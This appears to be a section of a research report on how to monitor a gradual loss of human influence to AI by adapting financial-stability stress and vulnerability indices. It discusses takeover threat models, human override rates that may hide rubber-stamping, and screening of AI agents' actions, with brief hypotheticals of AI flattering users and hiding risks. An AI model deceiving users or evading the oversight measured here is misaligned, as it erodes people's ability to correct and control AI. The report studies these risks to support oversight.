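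## Does the distinction between stress and vulnerability apply to a loss of human influence?

The concept of vulnerability applies easily. People can come to depend on AI systems in ways that are hard to reverse long before anything goes wrong, much as Lehman depended on lenders who could leave within days. It is doubtful that the concept of stress applies, because a loss of influence might never produce anything as visible as a bank run.

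### Why institutions might stop serving people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the best-known account of such a loss, argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people pass them on. This dependence gives people influence over institutions in addition to formal rights such as voting. For example, workers can strike, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

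If AI does the same work better and more cheaply, that hold weakens, even if every formal right remains and no AI system tries to seize power. Each step can be sensible, since a company that replaces its analysts with AI saves money and one that refuses may lose business to its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues compare governments in this situation to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens' work and so have less reason to listen to those citizens.

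Losses in one area can also speed up losses in another. Economic power shapes what people read and what politicians decide, and cultural change affects how people vote and spend. Suppose AI companies pay most of a country's taxes. The government then has a reason to relax its rules on replacing workers with AI, which makes it rely on those companies even more. People who lose out economically can normally seek help through politics, but in this case their political influence is shrinking too.

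Kulveit writes in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* that civilisation serves human ends mostly because humans are extremely useful to it. Usefulness can't be the only reason, since many countries support people who are too old or ill to work. But the voters and officials who maintain that support expect to grow old themselves, and nobody knows what would happen to it if the economy needed few people of any age.

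### What critics say, and the replies

A common reaction is that people never had much control. *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, adds that an individual has always had almost no bargaining power against a society united against him, but that this rarely matters because societies seldom unite. On this view, AI systems in China and America are also unlikely to collude, so checks and balances will probably last.

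The point about collusion doesn't refute Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because the mechanism they describe is competition, which can lead companies and governments to replace people even if they never coordinate. The point about control is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to measure a decline. Human influence was always partial and uneven, so a falling indicator means little unless someone has established how much influence people had before.

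*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, another blog post, objects in more detail. It argues that if wages disappear but AI systems own nothing, all income goes to the human owners of capital. They can have AI invest it for them, and their spending still decides which products and which culture succeed. Since few people own much capital, the author expects power to become extremely concentrated among humans, rather than a loss of influence by everyone. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Gradual Disempowerment* also thinks concentration is more likely.

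Much of the dispute concerns misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals that the people in charge of it did not intend. One critic guesses that all humans losing influence without misalignment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Moderate misalignment might not last, because millions of AI researchers could work on fixing it.

Kulveit replied that the value of owning capital depends on the state's willingness to enforce ownership, so people who live on capital income need the state more. Income can also go to someone in name only. Medieval English kings had a real say over customs revenue, but today the tax authority collects it in the king's name and he has almost no say over it. Kulveit also argued that consumers get many of their preferences from the culture around them, so whoever produces most of that culture shapes what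 they want.

The author countered that property already depends entirely on the state, and that humans would own the AI systems that produce culture. Another participant pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The disagreement remains open, but it suggests that a monitor should show who holds influence as well as how much humans hold in total, because a stable total could hide the concentration that critics expect.

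A further objection is that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, so most of the work can wait until we understand the problem better. This assumes that people would notice and could still act. The same author tried to construct a scenario in which they wouldn't. In this scenario, users prefer AI that flatters them, and developers stop offering AI that is truthful about the risks because it makes them look bad. The few people who still give warnings seem to be attacking everyone else's way of life. The author found this scenario more convincing than expected, but still unlikely.

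*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) credits accounts of a gradual loss of human influence with bringing social systems into the debate, but argues that they do not explain the social mechanisms in enough detail. This makes monitoring harder. The Federal Reserve watches leverage because economists can explain how it turns a fall in prices into forced sales. To monitor human influence in the same way, researchers would have to explain which kinds of dependence weaken it, and how quickly.

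### What researchers propose to measure

Kulveit and colleagues suggest indicators for the economy, culture and the state. The economic indicators include AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital, and the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. For culture, they suggest tracking how much widely consumed content comes from AI. For the state, they suggest tracking the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it, and how much democratic processes still affect outcomes.

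*Tracking AI Influence*, a small website, is a simple dashboard that already gathers indicators and news on the subject. *The AI Power Disparity Index* proposes a composite index of the power that different actors have to shape AI, on the grounds that no such index or set of indicators existed. It would compare companies, governments and others, so it would measure something closer to the concentration of power that concerns the critics than to a loss of influence by all humans.

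Moon and Boudreaux (2026) make the most exact proposal, in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, published by the US research organisation RAND. Their proposal uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle the outcome whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any single member would end that power. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

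In this invented example, a committee of five decides by simple majority. Any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are always ten such coalitions. In each row below, an AI system replaces one more person.

| Committee | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 humans | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 humans, 1 AI | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 humans, 2 AIs | 1 | 9 | 0 |
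| 2 humans, 3 AIs | 0 | 9 | 1 |

The last replacement looks no bigger than the others, but after it the AI systems can decide alone and the humans no longer can. Moon and Boudreaux warn that no single change appears catastrophic, and recommend tracking the composition of these coalitions over time. They also suggest minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure.

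AI can also reduce human agency without replacing any voters. An institution may remove people from its decisions, or AI may draw up the list of options. Five humans who choose from an AI's shortlist still match the top row of the table, so counting votes alone would miss the change.

Moon and Boudreaux's model has a formal end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. As they summarise it, this end state would also describe a small group of people who decided everything, so a monitor would need data on the coalition's members to distinguish that case from a loss of human influence.

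RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview with Boudreaux, suggests simpler warning signs, such as how often humans override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how many kinds of task a system handles. He and his colleagues are developing "agency audits", which would assess what each new model might do to human decision-making.

Figures of this kind are hard to interpret. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that many proposed metrics don't distinguish uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. For example, a programmer who has AI write all her code may be able to build far more of what she wants.

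The override rate has the same weakness. Suppose an AI system makes 50 errors in 1,000 decisions and human reviewers correct 40 of them, so the override rate is 4 per cent. A year later the rate is 0.8 per cent. The system may now make only 10 errors, of which the reviewers correct 8, or it may still make 50, of which they correct only 8 because they now approve almost everything.

The same post suggests testing this by sending reviewers cases that they ought to flag. The low override rate is probably good news if they catch 80 per cent of the planted errors, but if they catch 16 per cent, they are rubber-stamping. A commenter adds that such tests mostly cover the failures that designers expect. The tests can also miss institutional problems, such as managers who ignore a correctly flagged error because they fear liability.

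### Where the financial terms fit

Applied to human influence, a vulnerability would be dependence that is hard to reverse, and stress would be a visible failure by people to steer. None of the works on human influence described above sorts its indicators this way. The last column of the table sorts them by analogy with the OFR's definitions.

| Sign | Who suggests watching it | Classification by analogy |
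|---|---|---|
| Humans disappear from the smallest groups able to decide | Moon and Boudreaux | Vulnerability |
| Nobody has the expertise to restore human decisions | Moon and Boudreaux | Vulnerability |
| Reviewers approve planted errors | *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* | Vulnerability |
| AI's share of GDP rises | Kulveit and colleagues | Vulnerability, if people could not manage without it |
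| Humans override AI less often | RAND | Unclear |
| Democratic processes have less effect on outcomes | Kulveit and colleagues | Stress |
| An authority overturns an automated decision and nothing changes | None of these works | Stress |

An imaginary benefits agency automates its decisions. At first it still employs people who can work out a claim by hand, but over ten years they retire and nobody replaces them. Its service may be faster and cheaper than ever. Having no one who can do the work by hand is a vulnerability, even if the agency never needs them. Stress occurs if a court orders the agency to recalculate 10,000 claims by a different rule and it can't.

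In finance, investors and lenders trade every day, so market prices react as soon as enough of them lose confidence, but a loss of human influence becomes visible only when somebody tries to exert influence. If no court ever challenges the agency, a stress index has nothing to record, and a long run of low readings could mean either that people are in control or that they have stopped trying to exert control.

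One remedy is for the agency to create the test deliberately, by giving human staff a random sample of claims once a year and measuring how long they take. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires keeping the necessary expertise and institutional knowledge. This exercise would be closer to the Bank of England's stress tests of banks than to the CISS, because it measures how the system would cope with an event that has not happened.

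### Would there be an acute phase?

Researchers disagree about whether the process would ever reach a crisis. *Dimensional Characterization*, like the work of the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, describes small disruptions that weaken society's resilience until a critical event triggers a catastrophe.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one pathway in which widespread use of AI leads to the loss of viable jobs, and finally to people being unable to afford basic necessities. Unemployment and poverty would show up in ordinary statistics long before that last stage.

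Kulveit and colleagues say their account differs from Kasirzadeh's because it needs no triggering event. They also note that prosperity could hide the loss of influence. If an economy grows from 100 to 400 while the share that people direct falls from 90 to 40 per cent, the amount they direct still grows from 90 to 160. Most people could be better off every year while they lost control of most of the economy. Calm markets posed a similar problem for supervisors before 2007, but in that case a crisis eventually followed.

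Better AI could make the weakness worse. MIT describes an economic model in which people who get accurate answers from AI make less effort to learn for themselves. Those efforts also maintained the community's general knowledge, so that knowledge declines, possibly past a tipping point. In this model, modestly accurate AI can have a net benefit, but very accurate AI does more harm than good. A monitor that tracked only the quality of AI's answers would show steady improvement even as general knowledge declined.

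The distinction is hardest to apply to culture. *Memetic Capture* argues that people can in principle recognise economic and political losses, whereas cultural change alters the preferences they would use to judge it.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) calls the loss of human influence over culture "self-concealing", meaning that people may never feel a loss that would make them resist. If so, surveys, boycotts and elections would all fail to measure cultural stress.

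There is some evidence that disempowering uses of AI can feel good at the time. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude for signs that users might come away with a distorted view of reality or act against their own values. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases, but users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential for these harms. This finding is about individuals in single conversations, so it doesn't show that a whole society would approve of its own loss of influence, but it does make user satisfaction a poor indicator of stress.

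A commenter on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raised a partial counterexample, objecting that kings did not lose their power smoothly. Charles I was executed after he defied Parliament, and James II lost his throne. Later monarchs, with those examples in mind, gave up their remaining powers more peacefully. Anyone tracking royal influence would have seen several acute crises. But Charles and James knew what they were losing and fought to keep it, and *Memetic Capture* doubts that people would do the same.

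Visible stress therefore seems more likely in the economy and the state than in culture. Even in the first two, it might not appear until people have lost the means to respond.

### What if influence doesn't come back?

Financial stress usually subsides. Markets reopen, banks rebuild their capital, and economists add the episode to their data. Boudreaux gives three reasons why lost human influence might not return. AI systems in control would have to decide to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from every institution that relied on it would be costly and complex.

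A society with little human influence may still be able to regain it, though. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes human agency on a conceptual scale from 0, for none, to 1, for strong influence. Permanent disempowerment requires both a loss of influence and the lasting absence of any realistic way to restore it. Two societies could both score 0.3, even if one had trained staff and working courts that could restore influence and the other had neither. A single index would give them the same reading, which is a reason to report the level of influence and the ability to restore it separately.

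Irreversibility also changes what monitoring can achieve. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models AI agents in finance and finds that, against an irreversible event, no amount of monitoring or intervention while the system runs can replace structural measures taken beforehand. A simpler calculation, which is not from that paper, shows why. Suppose failures start at a rate of λ per year and end at a rate of μ. In the long run, the share of time spent in failure is

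λ ÷ (λ + μ)

If a failure starts after 25 normal years on average and lasts four, the failure rate λ is 0.04 per year and the recovery rate μ is 0.25, so the system spends about 14 per cent of its time in failure. Faster detection that halved the length of each failure would cut this to about 7 per cent. If failures never end, μ is zero and the long-run share is 100 per cent. How long the system lasts before failing then depends only on λ. At 0.04 per year, the chance of a permanent failure within 25 years is 63 per cent, however quickly anyone detects it.

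This is a strong argument against relying on a stress index for human influence, but a much weaker one against monitoring vulnerability. If a monitor shows that an agency is losing its last trained staff and the agency hires more, λ falls. People have to act on the measure before the failure, as supervisors do when they build up a capital buffer.

It would also be hard to learn which warnings to trust. The ECB's vulnerability indicator is based on only 19 home-grown crises, but economists could check its past readings against them. A permanent loss of human influence across a whole society would provide only one case, and the people who might have learned from it would no longer be in charge. Smaller, reversible losses in a single agency or profession are a more realistic source of evidence.

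### Who wants to copy the financial-stability bodies?

The idea of applying financial supervision to AI predates most of this debate. In *The AI power paradox* (2023), the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI company Inflection, proposed "technoprudentialism", modelled explicitly on macroprudential policy. Its aim would be to identify and reduce risks to global stability without stifling innovation.

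They called for a Geotechnology Stability Board modelled on the Financial Stability Board, the international body through which central banks, finance ministries and regulators assess weaknesses in the financial system and coordinate responses. The new board would pool expertise to prevent or respond to AI crises and deal directly with the most important technology companies, as financial authorities do with the largest banks. A separate scientific body, like the UN's climate panel, would regularly assess the state of AI and its risks.

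Bremmer and Suleyman want regulators to have direct access to important models, so that they can audit them instead of tracking their abilities from a distance. They don't specify indicators, thresholds or a division between stress and vulnerability. They argue that some harms could be irreversible, so governance should prevent them rather than respond afterwards. But the board they propose would focus mainly on geopolitical stability and dangerous disruptions, and a slow loss of human influence might not threaten stability or cause such disruptions for a long time.

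Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, goes much further into measurement. He proposes a system for the AI that developers use inside their own companies, often before the public sees it. One part routes reports of dangerous abilities or security breaches to a government clearinghouse and on to expert groups with prepared responses. The other is a dashboard of three metrics for each model:

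- Effective Compute-at-Risk estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do. It multiplies the computing power used in training by the model's autonomy and its reach, both on a scale from 0 to 1.
- Cumulative Red-Team Hours counts the hours that experts have spent trying to make the model fail, with more weight for independent testers and those with fuller access.
- The Alignment Robustness Score measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

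Suppose a model has 100 units of computing power, autonomy of 0.5 and reach of 0.2. Its Compute-at-Risk is 10. If the developer then connects it to more systems and its reach rises to 0.6, its Compute-at-Risk triples to 30, although the model itself is unchanged. High risk or low robustness would trigger stricter controls, such as network isolation or independent audits.

Mehta also proposes a Capability Surge Index, based mainly on how fast total Compute-at-Risk is growing across the leading developers. He models its role on that of the credit-to-GDP gap in setting the countercyclical buffer. Officials would have to respond to the index publicly but could still use their judgement. He warns that neither measure can distinguish a dangerous boom from a harmless one.

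Mehta's autonomy and reach scores share a drawback with the heatmaps. The scores compare a model with the most autonomous or most widely deployed system so far, so the benchmark moves as AI advances. A model that scored 1 for autonomy could score lower a year later without becoming less autonomous. Mehta considers this appropriate for overseeing the leading developers, but it would be a serious flaw in a measure of human influence, which has to detect slow movement across the whole field.

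Mehta acknowledges that the comparison with banking has limits. AI has no balance sheet to audit, and no market continuously reprices the risk that a developer poses. Capabilities change within weeks or quarters, whereas credit cycles take years. Central banks can lend to a financial system in trouble, but there is no equivalent rescue once a misaligned system has spread. The ratios and tiers could therefore look rigorous and give false assurance, because AI lacks the conditions that make them work in banking. Mehta proposes testing the metrics in exercises before anyone relies on them.

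Mehta also worries that a government could use the reporting system for surveillance or to coerce companies. This risk matters for monitoring human influence because a body set up to watch for a concentration of power would itself hold a good deal of power. He suggests strict limits on how the data can be used and laws that expire unless legislators renew them.

Financial authorities have also started to watch AI. *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026) warns about the risks of frontier AI and the danger of a disorderly market correction. Bailey is concerned with financial stability, and Mehta with the safety of developers' internal systems. Either approach could record that an institution had handed more of its work to AI, but neither includes a measure of whether people could take that work back.

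## Could the financial methods be run on data about human influence?

The formulas would accept the data, since any series of numbers has ranks and correlations. Whether the results would mean anything is another matter. The designers of the financial instruments had markets in mind, which fall and recover, whereas human influence might fall and stay down. They could also count on five things:

- New readings arrive often. The daily CISS uses only series that appear every business day.
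- The history includes good times and bad. The OFR required at least two recessions and expansions.
- It is clear which direction is worse.
- There have been crises against which to test a warning.
- The series has no trend that something harmless could explain.

Two real series show how far data on human influence fall short of what the financial methods need. One is long but only loosely related to influence, and the other is much more closely related but began in 2026.

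### Pay as a share of income since 1929

In the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6 per cent of US gross domestic income, everything people and companies earn from production in the country. The figure is from the Commerce Department, as reported in Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). Corporate profits reached a record share in the same quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). If companies serve people partly because they need workers, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, a fall in the workers' share could be a sign that companies need workers less.

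The history is long enough, since FRED's *Shares of gross domestic income* has annual figures from 1929, when the share was 49.5 per cent. The latest quarter is slightly above that record low, but 2026 is on track to be the first year since 1929 below 50 per cent. If the whole year came in at 49.6 per cent, 97 of the 98 annual readings would be at or above it, and a heatmap that treated a low share as dangerous would colour 2026 red.

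It is much less certain which direction counts as "worse". Between 1929 and 1932 the US economy collapsed and millions of people lost their jobs, yet employees' share of income rose from 49.5 to 52.9 per cent, because profits shrank faster than pay. On the same heatmap, 1932 would have appeared as the safest year so far. In the data FRED published in October 2023, the share also rose during the pandemic, from 53.4 per cent in 2019 to 54.6 per cent in 2020, then fell to 52.2 per cent by 2022.

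The series also has trends with other causes. It leaves out what self-employed people earn, and many more Americans worked for themselves in 1929, often on farms, which probably explains part of the low starting point. Another official measure includes an estimate for the self-employed and covers only the business sector. It was 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, notes that this is down from 63.9 per cent in early 2000 and is the lowest reading since the series began in 1947.

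Most of that fall can't be due to today's AI. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports that Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dates its start to 2001. The OFR's rule on trends would probably exclude both series because of their long declines. But a monitor of human influence is meant to detect long declines, so excluding every series that has one would remove most of what it is looking for.

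Even a perfect measure of pay would show only how income is divided between employees and everyone else. A chief executive's salary counts as pay, and a nurse's pension fund receives profits. A fall in pay's share of income does not show who makes decisions. It is equally consistent with the critics' forecast, in which a few owners of capital gain power, and with everybody losing influence.

There is also no agreed list of past losses of human influence to test the series against, so nobody can calculate the AUC, the usual score for early-warning indicators.

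### Six months of AI-led research

Anthropic, which makes Claude, publishes a data series closer to the subject. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that AI carries out. It puts the share led by Claude at under 1 per cent in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story carried by KSL, instead gives the starting point as 1 per cent in March.

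The meaning of "leads" comes from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026) divides the work of an AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 by how far AI automates it. The top three ratings matter here:

| Rating | What AI does | What people do | Share of Anthropic's work at this rating or higher, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, collaborates | Large parts of the task | Direct closely, make the decisions, put the parts together | More than 90% |
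| 4, leads | Most of the task, from a general request | Supervise, correct and approve | 26% |
| 5, autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing | 0% |

AI had taken over nearly all of the work, a quarter or none, depending on the threshold used. More than 64 per cent of the work scored exactly 3, one step below "leads", so the headline figure could rise very quickly if AI became slightly better at many tasks at once.

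This series has a clearer direction than the pay share. According to Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026), Anthropic tracks the move from "collaborates" to "leads" because AI might start making more consequential decisions, such as which research to pursue. But a share of work can't show that directly, since one choice of research direction can matter more than a thousand routine tasks. The figures also describe only AI's role. They don't compare its performance with that of human researchers, as EconoTimes' *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) notes, so they can't show whether handing over the work was wise.

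At a rating of 4, people still approve the results, and much depends on how carefully they do it. Anthropic also reported that it screened every action its AI agents took in August and blocked about one in 47,000. With more than a billion decisions that month, it blocked at least 21,000 actions. The low rate could mean that the agents behaved well or that the screening missed things, and the rate at which people override AI is ambiguous in the same way.

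Six months is a very short history. Even monthly readings from February to August would give only seven data points, so each of the OFR's six colours would cover about one month. Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective and warns that future AI research might not resemble today's human workflow at all, in which case the list of tasks would miss what mattered.

Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic's own models produce the ratings, although the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor the figures. METR could publish its main conclusions in a related review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* says that the available information about the industry as a whole comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by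 companies.

Policy would also affect the figures. Anthropic expects them to shift if AI companies agree to slow down together. If they then fell, the cause might be the agreement rather than a lasting recovery of human control, much as a stress index falls after a rescue.

### A steady decline, scored by rank

A more direct measure would be the share of decisions that people make. Anthropic has studied who decides what in about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its programming tool, but those sessions cover a single product over seven months. Testing the financial methods on a long series therefore requires invented data.

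Suppose people make 90 per cent of the important decisions in year 1, and the share falls by 3 points every year. It reaches 63 per cent in year 10 and 3 per cent in year 30. The calculations below are original to this report and apply the published financial formulas to this decline.

Each new year is the worst so far, so if the method ranks each year against the years before it, the percentile is always 1 and the colour is always red. The colour is the same in year 2, when people make 87 per cent of decisions, as in year 30, when they make 3 per cent.

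The OFR's method also scores past years again whenever new data arrive. The table numbers its six colours from 1 (green) to 6 (red):

| Year | Decisions made by people | Colour in that year | Colour when scored again in year 10 | Colour when scored again in year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 78% | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 63% | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 20 | 33% | 6 | – | 4 |
| 30 | 3% | 6 | – | 6 |

Year 5 is red at first because it is the worst of five. With ten years of data, it ranks fifth out of ten, which puts it at 0.50 and in the third colour. By year 30 it is green. The alarm would have been at its maximum all along, and people would probably have stopped paying attention to it. But someone who looked at the chart in year 30 would see a smooth passage from green to red and might conclude that there had been many quiet years before the trouble began.

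### The same decline, measured by changes

The St. Louis Fed replaced levels with daily changes in its stress index because long trends had hidden sudden moves. Doing the same with data on human influence would hide the long-term decline that the monitoring is meant to detect.

If the share falls by exactly 3 points every year, the changes don't vary, so a standard score can't be calculated. Suppose instead that the falls alternate between 2.5 and 3.5 points, averaging 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A fall of 3 points then scores zero, which counts as normal. A fall of 5 points scores four standard deviations worse than normal, so the method is good at detecting acceleration. But a year with no fall would score six standard deviations better than normal, even though people had regained none of the lost share.

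Two other financial benchmarks have the same problem. Aikman and colleagues measured some indicators as deviations from a ten-year moving average. In this example, the average of the previous ten years is always 16.5 points above the current reading, so the signal never changes after the first decade. The trend used to calculate the credit-to-GDP gap works even worse. It can follow a steady decline exactly, because the decline is a straight line, so the gap is zero in every year.

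Financial methods can ignore slow changes because a supervisor usually wants to disregard slow growth in debt that has a harmless cause. Using them to monitor human influence would be a problem, because there the danger is the slow change itself.

### What the CISS would do if everything declined together

The CISS combines ranks with correlations, so it should work best when trouble spreads to every market. Suppose it were applied to human influence, and people were losing 3 points of influence a year in the economy, half a point in the state and 6 points in culture.

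Every reading in every domain is a new record for loss, so every rank is 1. All the ranks are equally far above the midpoint of 0.5, so every correlation is also 1. The index is therefore 1 throughout. It is the same whether people have lost a tenth of their influence or nearly all of it, and it does not reflect that culture is declining twelve times as fast as the state.

Real data would be noisier, so the index would hover a little below 1. If the decline stopped at a very low level, the index would stay high for a while. But as low readings came to make up most of the history, new ones would rank closer to the middle, and the small movements in different domains would no longer coincide. The index would then fall back towards ordinary values even though human influence was still very low.

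The index would also give a poor warning if only one domain failed. Suppose that every year influence over the state declines while the other two domains improve. In year 20 the state's rank is 1, the others' ranks are 0.05, and the state is negatively correlated with both. The index is about 0.09. In finance, a low reading makes sense when only one market fails, because companies that can't sell bonds may still get bank loans. It is much less clear that a free culture could make up for a government that people no longer control.

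The frequency of the data is another problem. In the daily CISS, an observation's weight in the correlations halves after a little over four trading days. With the same setting, halving would take more than a year for quarterly data and more than four years for annual data, so an index built to detect sudden panics would reflect an average over several years.

### Reference levels, and who would fix them

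Four changes to the design follow from these results. The set is also original to this reference, although parts of it have precedents.

The most important change is to compare each reading with levels fixed in advance instead of with its own history. If the levels are 75, 50 and 25 per cent, the invented series falls below them in years 7, 15 and 23. Later readings don't change the colour given to year 5, and a reader can tell a mild loss from a severe one. The Basel guide for the countercyclical buffer is somewhat similar because it ties the buffer rate to fixed sizes of the credit gap, though the gap itself depends on a moving trend.

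The Basel Committee had decades of banking crises to consult, but nobody knows which levels of human influence are dangerous. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that Kulveit and colleagues list identifying these levels as a research priority, and warns that small losses of control might go undetected until people have already ceded authority. Anyone who wants to use fixed levels would therefore have to either wait years for the research or adopt a provisional set that is partly arbitrary.

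Sometimes a level can be set from a concrete task. For example, a court might order a benefits agency to recalculate 6,000 claims by hand within three months. If a trained clerk can do 100 a month, the agency needs 20 clerks. If it has 60 now and loses four a year, it will reach that level in ten years. A rank would show red from the first departure, but with a fixed level managers can see how long they have to hire. This method works only for tasks that someone can specify, so it can't be used for most of culture.

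*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* acknowledges that any assessment of human influence involves value judgements about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. Deciding who makes these judgements is the harder problem, because statistics can't settle them.

AI companies have the data and have begun to discuss limits of their own. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that each company adopt common limits based partly on how well its models predict text after the first stage of training. A company would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. Tying a limit to a condition for passing it would suit human influence well. For example, an agency could agree not to automate more than half its decisions until its staff had shown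 that they could resume making them.

Kaplan sees drawbacks in relying on that one measure, which doesn't depend on the later stage that teaches models to write code or solve science problems, so progress at that stage could leave it unchanged. A limit on AI-led work would have a similar weakness. A company close to a limit of 30 per cent could rate borderline tasks as 3 instead of 4, and with most of its work at 3, it would have many to choose from.

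Companies therefore shouldn't set the levels by which others judge them. A legislature has a better claim, but it might come to depend on those companies for tax revenue, which is part of the process the monitor is supposed to detect. An independent agency would be less exposed to that pressure but also less accountable to voters. Perhaps the least bad arrangement is for legislators to set the levels and a separate body to measure against them, with stricter levels taking effect at once and looser ones only after the next election. That would slow a government that wanted to loosen the levels, but it would not help if voters themselves had stopped caring, as *Memetic Capture* warns they might.

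### Levels beside changes, with the old versions kept

A level shows how much influence is left, and a change shows how fast it is going. Together they give a rough estimate of the time remaining:

years until the next level = (current share − level) ÷ yearly fall

If people make 85 per cent of a society's decisions and that share falls by 6 points a year, it will reach 50 per cent in just under six years. A share of 60 per cent that falls by 1 point a year will take ten years. The first society looks safer if only the current shares are compared, but it will reach 50 per cent sooner.

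Yearly changes in people's share of influence are also misleading by themselves when the share is close to zero. The share can't fall below zero, so the yearly losses have to become small. Showing both the share and its yearly change requires little more than extra space on the page, but it gives up the single colour that makes a heatmap easy to read, and officials could quote whichever figure suited them.

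The time estimate also assumes that the recent pace will continue. Claude's share of leading work rose by about 25 points in six months. At that rate it would reach 100 per cent roughly a year and a half after August 2026, but two readings are too few to justify a linear projection. For fast-moving series, a range of possible dates would better reflect the uncertainty, though it might be too wide to help anyone decide.

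The monitor should also store every version of its data as published. Otherwise researchers can't tell later what officials could have seen at the time, which was a problem with the US stress indices. Stored versions could also clear up small discrepancies, such as whether Anthropic's series starts from under 1 per cent in February or from 1 per cent in March.

Storing data is cheap, but storage alone doesn't keep AI ratings comparable over time. If a new model replaces the one that does the rating, the figures may jump even though the work hasn't changed. One remedy is to keep a fixed sample of tasks and have both models rate it. If the old model rates 26 per cent of the sample as "leads" and the new one 31 per cent, 5 points of the next increase probably come from the change of model. This requires keeping old models running, along with records of tasks that companies regard as secret.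 METR's experience suggests that outsiders might see few of these records, and an archive that only the company can open wouldn't stop the company from altering them.

### A single number only for emergencies

A summary number is still useful when several institutions suddenly stop responding to people at the same time. It should be a direct count of failures, without using ranks.

Suppose courts, hospitals, power networks, tax offices and banks each run 50 tests a month in which a person orders an automated system to change what it is doing. Each of these five domains counts as failing if more than 10 per cent of its orders have no effect by the deadline. The summary number is the count of failing domains, and four or more is an emergency.

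If the true failure rate is 5 per cent, any one domain would cross the line by chance in about 4 per cent of months. If failures were independent, four or more of the five domains would cross it together only about once in 100,000 months. Failures won't be independent if all five domains rely on the same AI model, but counting how many cross the line together is meant to detect shared failures of this kind.

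The tests would take staff time and disrupt real services, and institutions would be tempted to make them easy. A more serious objection is that the number would be zero through most of a slow decline. In the invented series, people could make fewer decisions every year while the few orders they still gave kept working. Officials who remembered the low CISS readings of 2007 might understand that zero did not mean safety, but the public could easily assume it did.

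The authority could reduce that risk by publishing the count only when at least one domain fails, and by naming the failing domains alongside it. The names matter because the count treats all domains alike. If the armed forces were a sixth domain and only they stopped obeying civilian orders, the count would be 1, the same as for a failure in any other single domain.
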